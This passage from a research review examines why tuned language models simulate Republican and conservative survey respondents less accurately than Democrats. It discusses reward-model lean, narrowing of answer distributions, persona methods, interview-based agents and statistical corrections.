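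Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, scored left-leaning and right-leaning statements with several open reward models. Every model scored the left-leaning statements higher overall. The researchers then trained new reward models on truthfulness datasets with explicitly political content removed, to test whether raters' subjective preferences were responsible. In 11 of 12 cases, the new models still scored left-leaning statements higher.

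Tuning might therefore move a model to the left even if nobody involved prefers liberal answers. But the researchers built these reward models from Pythia, so the lean could have come from Pythia's left-heavy pretraining text instead of the truthfulness data.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found a different pattern in seven open reward models. Elle converted each model's scores for the answer options into a distribution and compared it with the answers of 60 groups in OpinionQA. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and poorly matched people with more extreme political views.

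The two results are compatible. A reward model that scores every option about equally produces a nearly even distribution, which resembles the answers of groups whose members disagree. The model can still score the liberal answer slightly higher on most questions, and tuning acts on that small difference.

Elle's experiment with personas may be more relevant to simulation. Telling the reward models to answer as a member of a group hardly changed their scores, and usually didn't improve the match with that group. If developers tuned a language model with rewards like these, a liberal answer would earn about the same reward whether or not the model was playing a conservative, which would make simulated conservatives too moderate. Elle did not tune any language models, so this is a prediction.

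### Tuning on a known mix of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of tuning data directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took 200 OpinionQA questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and reworded some of them to make training examples. They then tuned three base models on 11 versions of this data, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They repeated the experiment with pairs of groups that differed in education or religion.

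The researchers counted how many of a model's answers matched the majority answer of each party, n_D and n_R, and calculated

agreement = n_D / (n_D + n_R).

A model that copied the mix of answers in its training data would have an agreement of 0.7 when 70 percent of those answers were Democratic. On the questions covered in training, agreement was consistently further from 0.5 than the Democratic share was, so tuning amplified the imbalance. On other questions, agreement moved in the same direction but by less, and mostly stopped changing once one party supplied more than 70 percent of the answers. When the models reasoned before answering, agreement stayed close to the Democratic share.

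Tuning amplified whichever political lean the data had, so these methods don't favour liberals by themselves. By Ceron and colleagues' figures, more than 80 percent of the politically slanted documents in Olmo 3's tuning data leaned left, well past the point where the effect on new questions levelled off. But the effect on Olmo was probably weaker, because few of its tuning documents had any political lean, whereas Liu, Xu and colleagues' data consisted entirely of political questions.

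An early partisan lean can also be hard to remove. Another round of supervised tuning on balanced demonstrations brought a partisan model back to about 0.5, but balanced data had little effect with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a reward model. A strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral.

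All of these results concern default answers. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to simulation because it trained models to answer as particular political candidates. The training included written arguments, which the researchers also produced in progressive and conservative versions. Progressive arguments made the simulations of right-wing candidates much less accurate, while conservative arguments reduced accuracy less for left-wing candidates. The simulated candidates also drifted towards the centre, about as much with the conservative arguments as with the usual ones. The study suggests that this drift may come from the earlier alignment of the underlying model. A shift in the model's opinions would be expected to cause this kind of error, in which simulated answers are too moderate.

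### Better steering, but more for liberal stances

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) compared tuning methods on a task that did use personas. Each persona combined a group, such as political conservatives, with a stance on an issue, such as support for more military spending. The researchers used Pew surveys to choose 60 stances on which the paired groups differed most, 20 each for politics, race and gender. Seven models together wrote 105,000 statements.

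GPT-4 then labeled each statement as supporting either the assigned stance or its opposite. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on 1,200 statements. Steerability is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned stance.

Six of the models were Llama 2 models in two sizes, which allowed a comparison of tuning methods. The table shows average steerability across all stances and the average difference in meaning between pairs of statements, a measure of their variety.

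| Tuning method | Steerability | Variety, 7B model | Variety, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 81.1% | 0.522 | 0.535 |
| DPO | 87.8% | 0.431 | 0.478 |
| RLHF | 90.3% | 0.353 | 0.415 |

RLHF increased steerability towards both liberal and conservative stances, but more towards liberal ones. Tuning can therefore create a gap without making simulations of conservatives worse. For example, if steerability rose from 80 to 92 percent for liberal stances and from 80 to 88 percent for conservative ones, tuning would have created a four-point gap while improving both. Reversing the tuning to close that gap would make the simulations of both sides worse.

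All seven models were harder to steer toward political personas whose stance was unusual for their group, such as a liberal who wants more military spending. Average steerability was 92.5 percent for the usual combinations and 75.9 percent for the unusual ones. The models sometimes wrote in support of the group's typical stance instead of the persona's. People with such unusual combinations of views are common in Pew's data, where 44.5 percent of liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

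DPO raised steerability by about six points for the unusual political personas and about four for the usual ones. It therefore did not make this problem worse, but the statements became less varied. A model can reliably take an assigned stance and still express it in much the same way every time.

To test whether a model's default opinion limits what it can simulate, the researchers also checked whether the model was more steerable towards the stance it chose by default on each survey question. It was only 51.5 percent of the time, barely more than chance. The probability a model gave to a stance in the survey explained less than 2 percent of the variation in steerability. If tuning widens the gap by moving the default to the left, liberal defaults should have made conservative stances harder to write.

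That weakens the explanation less than it seems to, because the persona prompt stated the opinion the model had to express. A survey simulation usually gives only the person's background and leaves the model to supply the opinion, so the model's default can affect the answer more. The steerability scores also don't measure accuracy about conservatives, since the researchers did not compare the models' statements with ones written by real people. The RLHF models were also tuned on different data from the other four, and all the models had been tuned, so the results can't show what the whole process of tuning does to a base model.

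### When a group disagrees with itself

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries and used them to compare 13 base models with their tuned versions. Let P be the human distribution of answers, Q the model's, and U an even spread over the options. The score for a question is essentially

S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)],

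where TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of a distribution that has to move to match the other. A perfect model scores 100, and one that always spreads its answers evenly scores 0.

Tuning helped most when people agreed, by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942 across groups of questions. It reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). On a yes-or-no question, that is a split of about 76 to 24. Above that level of disagreement, the base models were more accurate.

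Hu and colleagues also split the effect of tuning into two parts. Tuning made answers less varied, which lowered the score by 1.74 points, but its other effects raised the score by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better.

They trace the loss to a difference in what the two stages of training penalise. Pretraining in effect minimises

D(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the distribution of human text and q the model's. RLHF has a target distribution too, but the roles are reversed, so the model's own probabilities do the weighting. Suppose the target is a 60 to 40 split and the model gives 99 to 1. With natural logarithms, the pretraining penalty is 1.18 and the reversed one is only 0.46. RLHF therefore does less to stop a model from dropping a common minority view.

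SimBench doesn't report whether this narrowing affects simulated Republicans more than simulated Democrats. Its five best models scored about five points lower when asked to simulate a group defined by party or ideology rather than the general population, but Hu and colleagues don't report left and right separately.

The comparison also mixes the effect of tuning with a change in measurement, because the researchers read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The tuned models' higher scores may therefore reflect their ability to describe a group rather than to answer as its members.

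### Views that tuning discourages

Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment makes it harder for models to simulate people whose traits or beliefs conflict with what developers want from an assistant. On a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others, the five best models all did worse than predicting an even spread of answers. The paper also lists conspiracy beliefs as an example, but its figure shows scores of 16 to 33 for those, which are poor but better than an even spread would get.

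On a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers obedience to authority and traditional morality, four of the five models scored between 25 and 29, and GPT-4.1 scored 62. Safety training therefore does not prevent every model from predicting such answers. The test is indirect, because the participants were not specifically conservatives, and the paper doesn't compare these scores with those of base models.

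Tuned models could also give neutral answers to avoid controversial views. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built on politicians' social media posts, found that tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1 to 22.1 percent in a Gemma model, from 0 to 11.4 percent in a Llama model and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent in a Qwen model. If the same happens when models simulate survey respondents, both parties will look too moderate. On a five-point scale, replacing a fifth of the answers with the midpoint of 3 moves an average of 4 down to 3.8 and an average of 2 up to 2.2. These errors are the same size, so a gap in accuracy would appear only where one party's real average is further from the midpoint than the other's.

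Outright refusals seem to matter little in surveys. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models chose the "refused" option as little as 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though their developers had encouraged them not to take sides on contentious issues.

### The same models with and without tuning

The most direct test compares the base and tuned versions of the same model when both answer as Republicans and as Democrats. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this for three pairs of models, using 59 Pew questions about the economy, each with four answer options. The models answered each question 100 times in their own words, and another language model matched the replies to the options. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the real group's, and the last row shows the distance for an even spread over the options.

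| Model | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Very liberal | Very conservative | Ideology gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.469 | 0.490 | +0.021 | 0.492 | 0.503 | +0.011 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.564 | 0.688 | +0.124 | 0.611 | 1.021 | +0.410 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.402 | 0.453 | +0.051 | 0.443 | 0.454 | +0.011 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.492 | 0.623 | +0.131 | 0.636 | 0.656 | +0.020 |
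| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.427 | 0.483 | +0.056 | 0.488 | 0.463 | −0.025 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.592 | 0.640 | +0.048 | 0.611 | 0.733 | +0.122 |
| Even spread | 0.712 | 0.503 | −0.209 | 0.768 | 0.498 | −0.270 |

Before tuning, all three models were slightly less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Tuning increased the error for every group, by an average of 0.117 for Democrats and 0.175 for Republicans, so the increase for Democrats was two-thirds as large. The average gap between the parties rose from 0.043 to 0.101, although it shrank slightly in the larger Olmo model. The average gap between very conservative and very liberal people rose from zero to 0.184, mostly because of Qwen.

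Narrowing could explain part of this. Real Republicans spread their answers more evenly than Democrats on these questions, so the even spread in the last row is closer to Republicans' answers than to Democrats'. All three tuned models were less accurate than the even spread for Republicans but more accurate for Democrats.

Narrowing probably isn't the whole explanation, though. If tuning had only made the answers too uniform, the party gap should also have widened when measured by total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options. But the average gap on that measure was 0.036 before tuning and 0.034 after. So tuning didn't increase the share of misplaced answers more for Republicans than for Democrats, but the misplaced answers were further from the right option. The study doesn't report signed errors, so we can't tell whether tuning moved simulated Republicans too far left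 or too far right.

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared six groups, including the four in the table, and found that the base models shrank the differences between them to about 70 percent of their real size. The mixture would produce this result if 30 percent of each answer came from a default opinion. The tuned models roughly doubled the differences, as they would if they exaggerated each group's views. But giving the same answer for every member of a group can also have this effect. If one group splits 60 to 40 and another 40 to 60, reducing each to its most common answer makes the groups look completely different, even though no simulated answer is more extreme than the one most of the group gave.

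The researchers suggest that tuning gives a model a fixed character, the helpful assistant, so a simulated Republican is that assistant playing a Republican. They also mention the simpler possibility that tuning makes all answers less varied, without creating any such character.

Asking models for percentages instead of individual answers gives a different result. The base models' estimates were less accurate for Democrats than for Republicans, by 0.165 to 0.200, largely because the estimates were little better than an even spread across the answer options. In two of the three pairs, tuning greatly improved the estimates for Democrats but changed those for Republicans much less, so the Democrats' disadvantage shrank or disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6, which made the most accurate estimates in the study, had an error of 0.224 for Democrats and 0.311 for Republicans. These results, like the steerability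 results, suggest that tuning can widen a gap by improving accuracy more for one party than the other.

Some of the difference between the base and tuned models in the three pairs may come from the prompts. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had said "I am a Democrat", while the tuned models were instructed to answer as a Democrat. The survey is also limited. It dates from 2019, covers only economic opinion and provides only group averages, so the models' answers can't be checked against those of individual respondents. The models are fairly small, and outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on the largest models because the companies behind them don't release the base versions.

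## What narrows the gap?

Researchers have tried to make simulated respondents more accurate by changing specific things, such as the training data or the persona prompt, so the effect of each change on the partisan accuracy gap is also evidence about the gap's causes. A change can reduce the error for both parties without narrowing the gap. For example, if the error falls from 0.20 to 0.10 for Republicans and from 0.15 to 0.05 for Democrats, the gap is still 0.05.

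### Training on survey results

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the four base models whose untuned scores appeared earlier, training them further on 3,229 questions from Pew polls that are not in OpinionQA. Each of the roughly 70,000 training examples named one of 22 groups and gave the full distribution of that group's answers to one question. Every group had the same number of examples, so Republicans counted as much as Democrats.

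Training minimises the same penalty as pretraining, Σ p log(p/q), averaged over groups and questions. For each answer, p is the share of the group that chose it and q is the probability the model gave it. If 30 percent of Republicans chose an answer and the model gave it 3 percent, that answer adds 0.3 × ln 10 = 0.69 to the penalty for that question.

Training reduced Llama-2-7B's error on OpinionQA from 0.196 to 0.105 for Republicans and from 0.172 to 0.099 for Democrats. The gap shrank by three-quarters, from 0.024 to 0.006. Part of that reduction came from the error falling for both groups. If the Republican error had fallen by the same 42 percent as the Democratic one, the gap would still have shrunk to 0.014. The rest came from the Republican error falling by a larger percentage.

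After training, the average gap across all four models fell from 0.044 to 0.011 on OpinionQA but stayed at 0.022 on the GSS questions. The table shows the gaps after training. Positive numbers mean lower accuracy for Republicans or conservatives.

| Model | Party gap, OpinionQA | Ideology gap, OpinionQA | Party gap, GSS | Ideology gap, GSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.006 | +0.003 | +0.020 | +0.018 |
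| Llama-2-13B | +0.009 | +0.005 | +0.025 | +0.022 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.013 | +0.010 | +0.024 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3-70B | +0.014 | +0.011 | +0.017 | +0.016 |

Before training, seven of these 16 gaps favoured the right. After training, all 16 favoured the left, though most were small. Llama-2-7B's answers did not depend on its persona labels before training but did afterwards, so its earlier gaps in favour of the right probably had little to do with how well it had learned either side's views.

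The effects of training fit missing knowledge about Republicans better than a fixed bias, such as a constant shift to the left. A fixed bias should be easy to train away, and the correction should carry over to any survey, whereas missing knowledge should be harder to fix because training on some questions would help most with similar ones. Training reduced the overall error about as much on the GSS as on OpinionQA, but it narrowed the average gap only on OpinionQA, whose questions come from Pew, like the training data. This isn't conclusive, because the models may also have learned something about Pew's wording or samples that helped more with Republicans.

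Other results suggest that the models already contained much of the knowledge they needed. Training on a random quarter of the data gave the three smaller models 72 to 78 percent of the total improvement. Llama-2-7B also improved for groups that were not in its training data. Its error for one of these groups, very conservative people, fell from 0.208 to 0.107, although the training data did include examples labelled "conservative".

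Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which had already been through alignment tuning. Its average error on OpinionQA fell from 0.308 to 0.109, almost the same as the fine-tuned base model's 0.106. Alignment tuning had therefore made the model's survey answers much worse, but fine-tuning reversed most of the damage. The recovery was less complete on the GSS, where the chat version's error was 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the base model. These figures are averages over all groups, so they don't show whether alignment tuning reduced accuracy more for Republicans.

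Fine-tuning works well only when the model is trained on the full distribution of each group's answers. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on only each group's most common answer had an error of 0.163, barely lower than the 0.173 without fine-tuning.

### Long life stories

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* leaves the model unchanged and replaces the short persona prompt with an invented life story. A base model writes the story by answering open-ended interview questions one at a time, with its earlier answers kept in context. A second model rejects answers that contradict the story or contain stray material such as computer code, but it doesn't restrict the opinions expressed. The researchers produced about 40,000 stories, asked the model about each narrator's demographics, including party, and then matched the stories to real survey respondents.

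The life stories were tested on three surveys about how partisans see each other. People rated the character of both parties in the first, judged how willing each party was to subvert democracy in the second, and guessed how the other side rated the parties in the third. The table compares the life stories with a question-and-answer prompt listing demographic facts, using the Wasserstein distance averaged over five base models. The gaps were calculated before rounding.

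| Survey | Short prompt, Democrats | Short prompt, Republicans | Gap | Life story, Democrats | Life story, Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 0.194 | 0.237 | +0.043 | 0.090 | 0.137 | +0.047 |
| Subversion | 0.142 | 0.174 | +0.032 | 0.104 | 0.139 | +0.035 |
| Others' ratings | 0.175 | 0.242 | +0.066 | 0.093 | 0.140 | +0.047 |

Life stories reduced the average error for both parties on every survey, in some cases by about half. But they narrowed the gap on only one survey and slightly widened it on the other two. If the gap came mainly from personas having too little detail, much more detailed ones should have reduced the error more for Republicans than for Democrats.

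The researchers then varied the stories, using one model, Mistral-Small, and the survey about others' ratings. Longer stories led to more accurate answers. Increasing the number of stories from 2,500 to 41,000 also improved accuracy, most of all for Democrats. This is some evidence against the idea that a shortage of Republican stories limited the simulation's accuracy, unless most of the added stories were about Democrats.

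Filtering out inconsistent stories cut the error by 54 percent for Republicans and 41 percent for Democrats. In the main results for this model and survey, the errors with filtered stories were 0.106 and 0.078. If the filtering test used the same stories, the errors without filtering would have been about 0.23 and 0.13, and filtering would have narrowed the gap from about 0.10 to 0.03. The unfiltered stories would also have been less accurate for Republicans than the short prompt, which had an error of 0.176, so much of the improvement for Republicans would have come from removing error that the long stories added.

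One possible reason is that when a story becomes incoherent, the simulated respondent's answers drift back towards the model's default opinion. If that default is closer to Democrats' views, the drift reduces accuracy more for simulated Republicans. Comparing the signed errors with and without filtering would test this, because the drift should make simulated Republicans too liberal when the stories are unfiltered.

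The researchers also gave life stories to GPT-4o, a tuned model, using a method in which simulated experts first write reflections on the persona. On the character survey, the errors were 0.155 for Democrats and 0.146 for Republicans, so the usual gap disappeared. However, both errors were larger than with the best base models, and the answers varied far too little. In one comparison, either of how the two parties rated Democrats or of a similar pair of ratings, the real averages differed by 1.63 points, or 2.21 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of 0.74. GPT-4o's averages differed by 1.26 points, or 3.63 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of only 0.35.

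### Interviews with real people

Interviews can include what a particular respondent thinks, which invented life stories can't. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and their views on subjects such as race and policing. They then gave GPT-4o each person's full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and had it answer 177 GSS questions as that person.

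The simulated answers matched the real ones 69 percent of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the simulation was 85 percent as accurate as the participants. With only age, gender, race and ideology in the prompt, it was 71 percent as accurate.

Interviews also made accuracy more even across ideological groups. The difference between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 12.4 percentage points with demographic prompts to 7.9 with interviews. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and found a smaller effect. The difference fell from 7.9 points with demographic prompts to 6.9 with interviews, which was not a statistically significant change. It was 5.2 points when the prompts included both the interviews and the participants' answers to other survey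 questions.

With only a few demographic facts, the newer model therefore had about as small a gap as GPT-4o had with a two-hour interview. The interviews may have helped partly by making up for a weaker model. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers also revised their analysis code.

These figures measure the difference between the best- and worst-predicted groups, so they don't show whether conservatives are simulated less accurately than liberals. The worst-predicted group could be moderates. The difference also tends to be above zero even if a model simulates every group equally well, because some groups will score higher by chance.

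Retesting participants could also help explain a gap. Suppose a model matches 70 percent of liberals' answers and 66 percent of conservatives', and on a retest liberals repeat 83 percent of their own answers and conservatives 78 percent. The raw gap is four percentage points, but in both groups the model matches participants' answers about 84 or 85 percent as often as participants repeat them. The gap would then reflect a difference in how consistently the two groups answer rather than in how well the model simulates them.

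### Known opinions and written reasoning

Telling the model what else a person believes is cheaper than interviewing that person. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with giving the model demographic facts. It used data from 5,775 users of Debate.org, a website where people argued and voted on topics from God to chess. Nine small open models predicted each user's later positions from the user's demographics, earlier positions, both or neither.

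The average score, on a scale where guessing gives about 50, was 50.5 with no information, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with earlier positions and 57.8 with both. On politics, earlier positions added little to demographics. But the demographics included political ideology, so this partly shows how much the models rely on a political label. Malone and colleagues report results by topic rather than by party. Michailidis and colleagues found that adding strong political statements to a persona makes it too partisan.

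Another approach is to train a model to reason towards the opinions of a particular person or party. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* trained a separate copy of a model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. Each copy first learned from example arguments, then wrote its own reasoning and was rewarded whenever its final answer matched the real one.

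This training to reason usually raised accuracy overall, but it did not close the gap, and the right was usually still the least accurately simulated group. For right-wing Swiss candidates and American respondents, training on the example arguments alone worked better on average than adding the reward stage. The American result is particularly uncertain because it rests on nine or fewer people per political group and 12 test questions each.

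Some of the American gap came from neutral answers, which the model predicted badly and right-wing respondents gave more often. Excluding those answers improved the scores for all groups, but the right's scores were still lower than the left's.

The researchers also reversed every Swiss candidate's answers and retrained the models, which turned left-wing candidates into artificial right-wing ones and vice versa. If only the models' political bias mattered, the two sides should have swapped scores. Scores for the originally left-wing candidates fell to roughly the right's original level, as expected from a bias. Scores for the originally right-wing candidates rose but did not reach the left's original level, which suggests that their answers were also harder to predict for some other reason. With only six candidates from each side, the test was too small to show how much each factor contributed.

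### Giving personas their own opinions

Several remedies make personas more detailed without making them less partisan. Bang and colleagues tried to make them less partisan by giving each persona stable departures from its party's line. They randomly assigned each one a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and opinions on particular issues that were more liberal or more conservative than is usual for its politics. Highly engaged personas had no such departures, while the least engaged had them on about four in five issues.

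The next step was to make each persona's answers more consistent by raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them, which turns a 60 to 40 split into about 94 to 6. This would normally make a simulated party too uniform, but here the variety is meant to come from differences between personas rather than from randomness in each persona's answers.

The simpler remedies, such as a higher sampling temperature or an instruction to hold mixed views, reduced the excessive correlations between opinions, but mostly by making answers noisier. When real people were asked again ten days later, they switched to the other side of the scale on 8.1 percent of answers. For one model, Qwen, simulated respondents built with the simpler remedies switched sides on 15 to 18 percent of answers when asked again, compared with 7.4 percent for the new personas.

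At the same level of consistency, the new method had a correlation error of 1.65 with Qwen on the online policy poll, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10, so the method removed about half of the avoidable error. Replacing the political departures with hobbies and daily routines made the results much worse, which rules out prompt length as the explanation for the improvement. The method was less successful with GPT-6.1-Sol. After the researchers matched its answers to each party's real percentages, an instruction to hold mixed views gave a lower error (1.91) than the new personas (2.22).

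This supports the view that models exaggerate because they treat party as a nearly complete guide to a person's opinions. It is weaker evidence about the gap, because Bang and colleagues pool or average the results for Democrats and Republicans. The method also draws departures in the same way for both parties, so it has no specific way to correct an error that affects only one.

### Correcting the answers with a human sample

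Researchers can also leave the model alone and correct its answers, using a small sample of real people. This works whatever caused the error, as long as they estimate the bias separately for each party. For people in one party who have both a real answer h and a simulated answer s, the estimated bias is

b = mean(s − h),

and the corrected average for a larger silicon sample is its simulated average minus b.

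Suppose 2,000 simulated Republicans average 3.4 on a five-point scale where 5 is the most conservative answer. Researchers then survey 100 real Republicans, who average 3.95, while simulated versions of the same 100 people average 3.35. The estimated bias is −0.6, and subtracting it from 3.4 gives a corrected average of 4.0. If simulated Democrats average 2.2 and their estimated bias is +0.2, their corrected average is 2.0.

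A single correction for both parties would not work here. With equal numbers in each party, the pooled bias is −0.2, so the correction adds 0.2 to every simulated response. The national average is then correct at 3.0, but simulated Republicans are still 0.4 too liberal, and the Democratic error has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4.

The correction is only as precise as the human sample allows. With n real people and N simulated ones, the standard error of the corrected average is approximately

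√[var(s − h)/n + var(s)/N].

Suppose real answers (h) have a standard deviation of 1.0, simulated answers (s) have one of 0.6, and the correlation between each person's real and simulated answers is 0.4. Then var(s − h) is 1 + 0.36 − 0.48 = 0.88, and the standard error is 0.095, compared with 0.100 from averaging the 100 real answers alone. The 2,000 simulated respondents therefore add only about as much precision as 11 more real ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 0.065, and they would add as much as about 139.

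Subtracting a constant also leaves the spread unchanged, so simulated Republicans would still be too uniform. Bang and colleagues instead correct the whole distribution by moving answers along the scale until the simulated percentages match the real ones. In the earlier example of ten Republicans, correcting the too-moderate group moves four people from 3 to 4 and two from 4 to 5, which makes the shares match and reduces the Wasserstein distance to zero.

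Matching a model's answer percentages to those of human respondents within each party removes the gap in distributional accuracy by construction, but researchers can do this only if they already know how each party answered the question. It also doesn't fix the correlations between opinions, which were still too far from the human ones when Bang and colleagues tried it.

Researchers can learn about the causes of the gap by estimating a correction on some questions and testing it on others. If the same correction works on every issue, the model has a fixed bias. If it improves simulated answers about climate but makes those about immigration less accurate, the bias depends on the issue, as we would expect from the default opinions that Aldahoul and colleagues measured.

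### What to report before relying on simulated partisans

Before relying on simulated partisans, a researcher should report the signed error and the spread of answers for each party, along with the error of a statistical model that uses the same traits. The table shows these figures for two invented models on a five-point question, where higher numbers are more conservative. Spread is the simulated standard deviation divided by the real one.

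| Model | Party | Signed error | Spread | Mean absolute error | Statistical model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Democrats | +0.10 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| A | Republicans | −0.50 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | Democrats | −0.30 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| B | Republicans | +0.30 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The partisan accuracy gap is 0.20 for Model A and 0.10 for Model B. Model A simulates Republicans as much too liberal, and half of its gap remains after subtracting the statistical model's error, so a correction estimated from real Republicans would help. Model B simulates both parties as too extreme and too uniform by the same amount. Its gap disappears after subtracting the statistical model's error because Republicans are harder to predict on this question, so adjusting only its simulated Republicans would be a mistake.

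Simulated answers can be as spread out as real ones just because they are random. Bang and colleagues asked each simulated respondent the same question twice, which shows whether the variation comes from differences between respondents or from noise.

Researchers should also repeat the simulation with at least one model from another developer. In Huang and Lee's vaccine study, two models erred in opposite directions, so a researcher who tried only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the direction of the bias.
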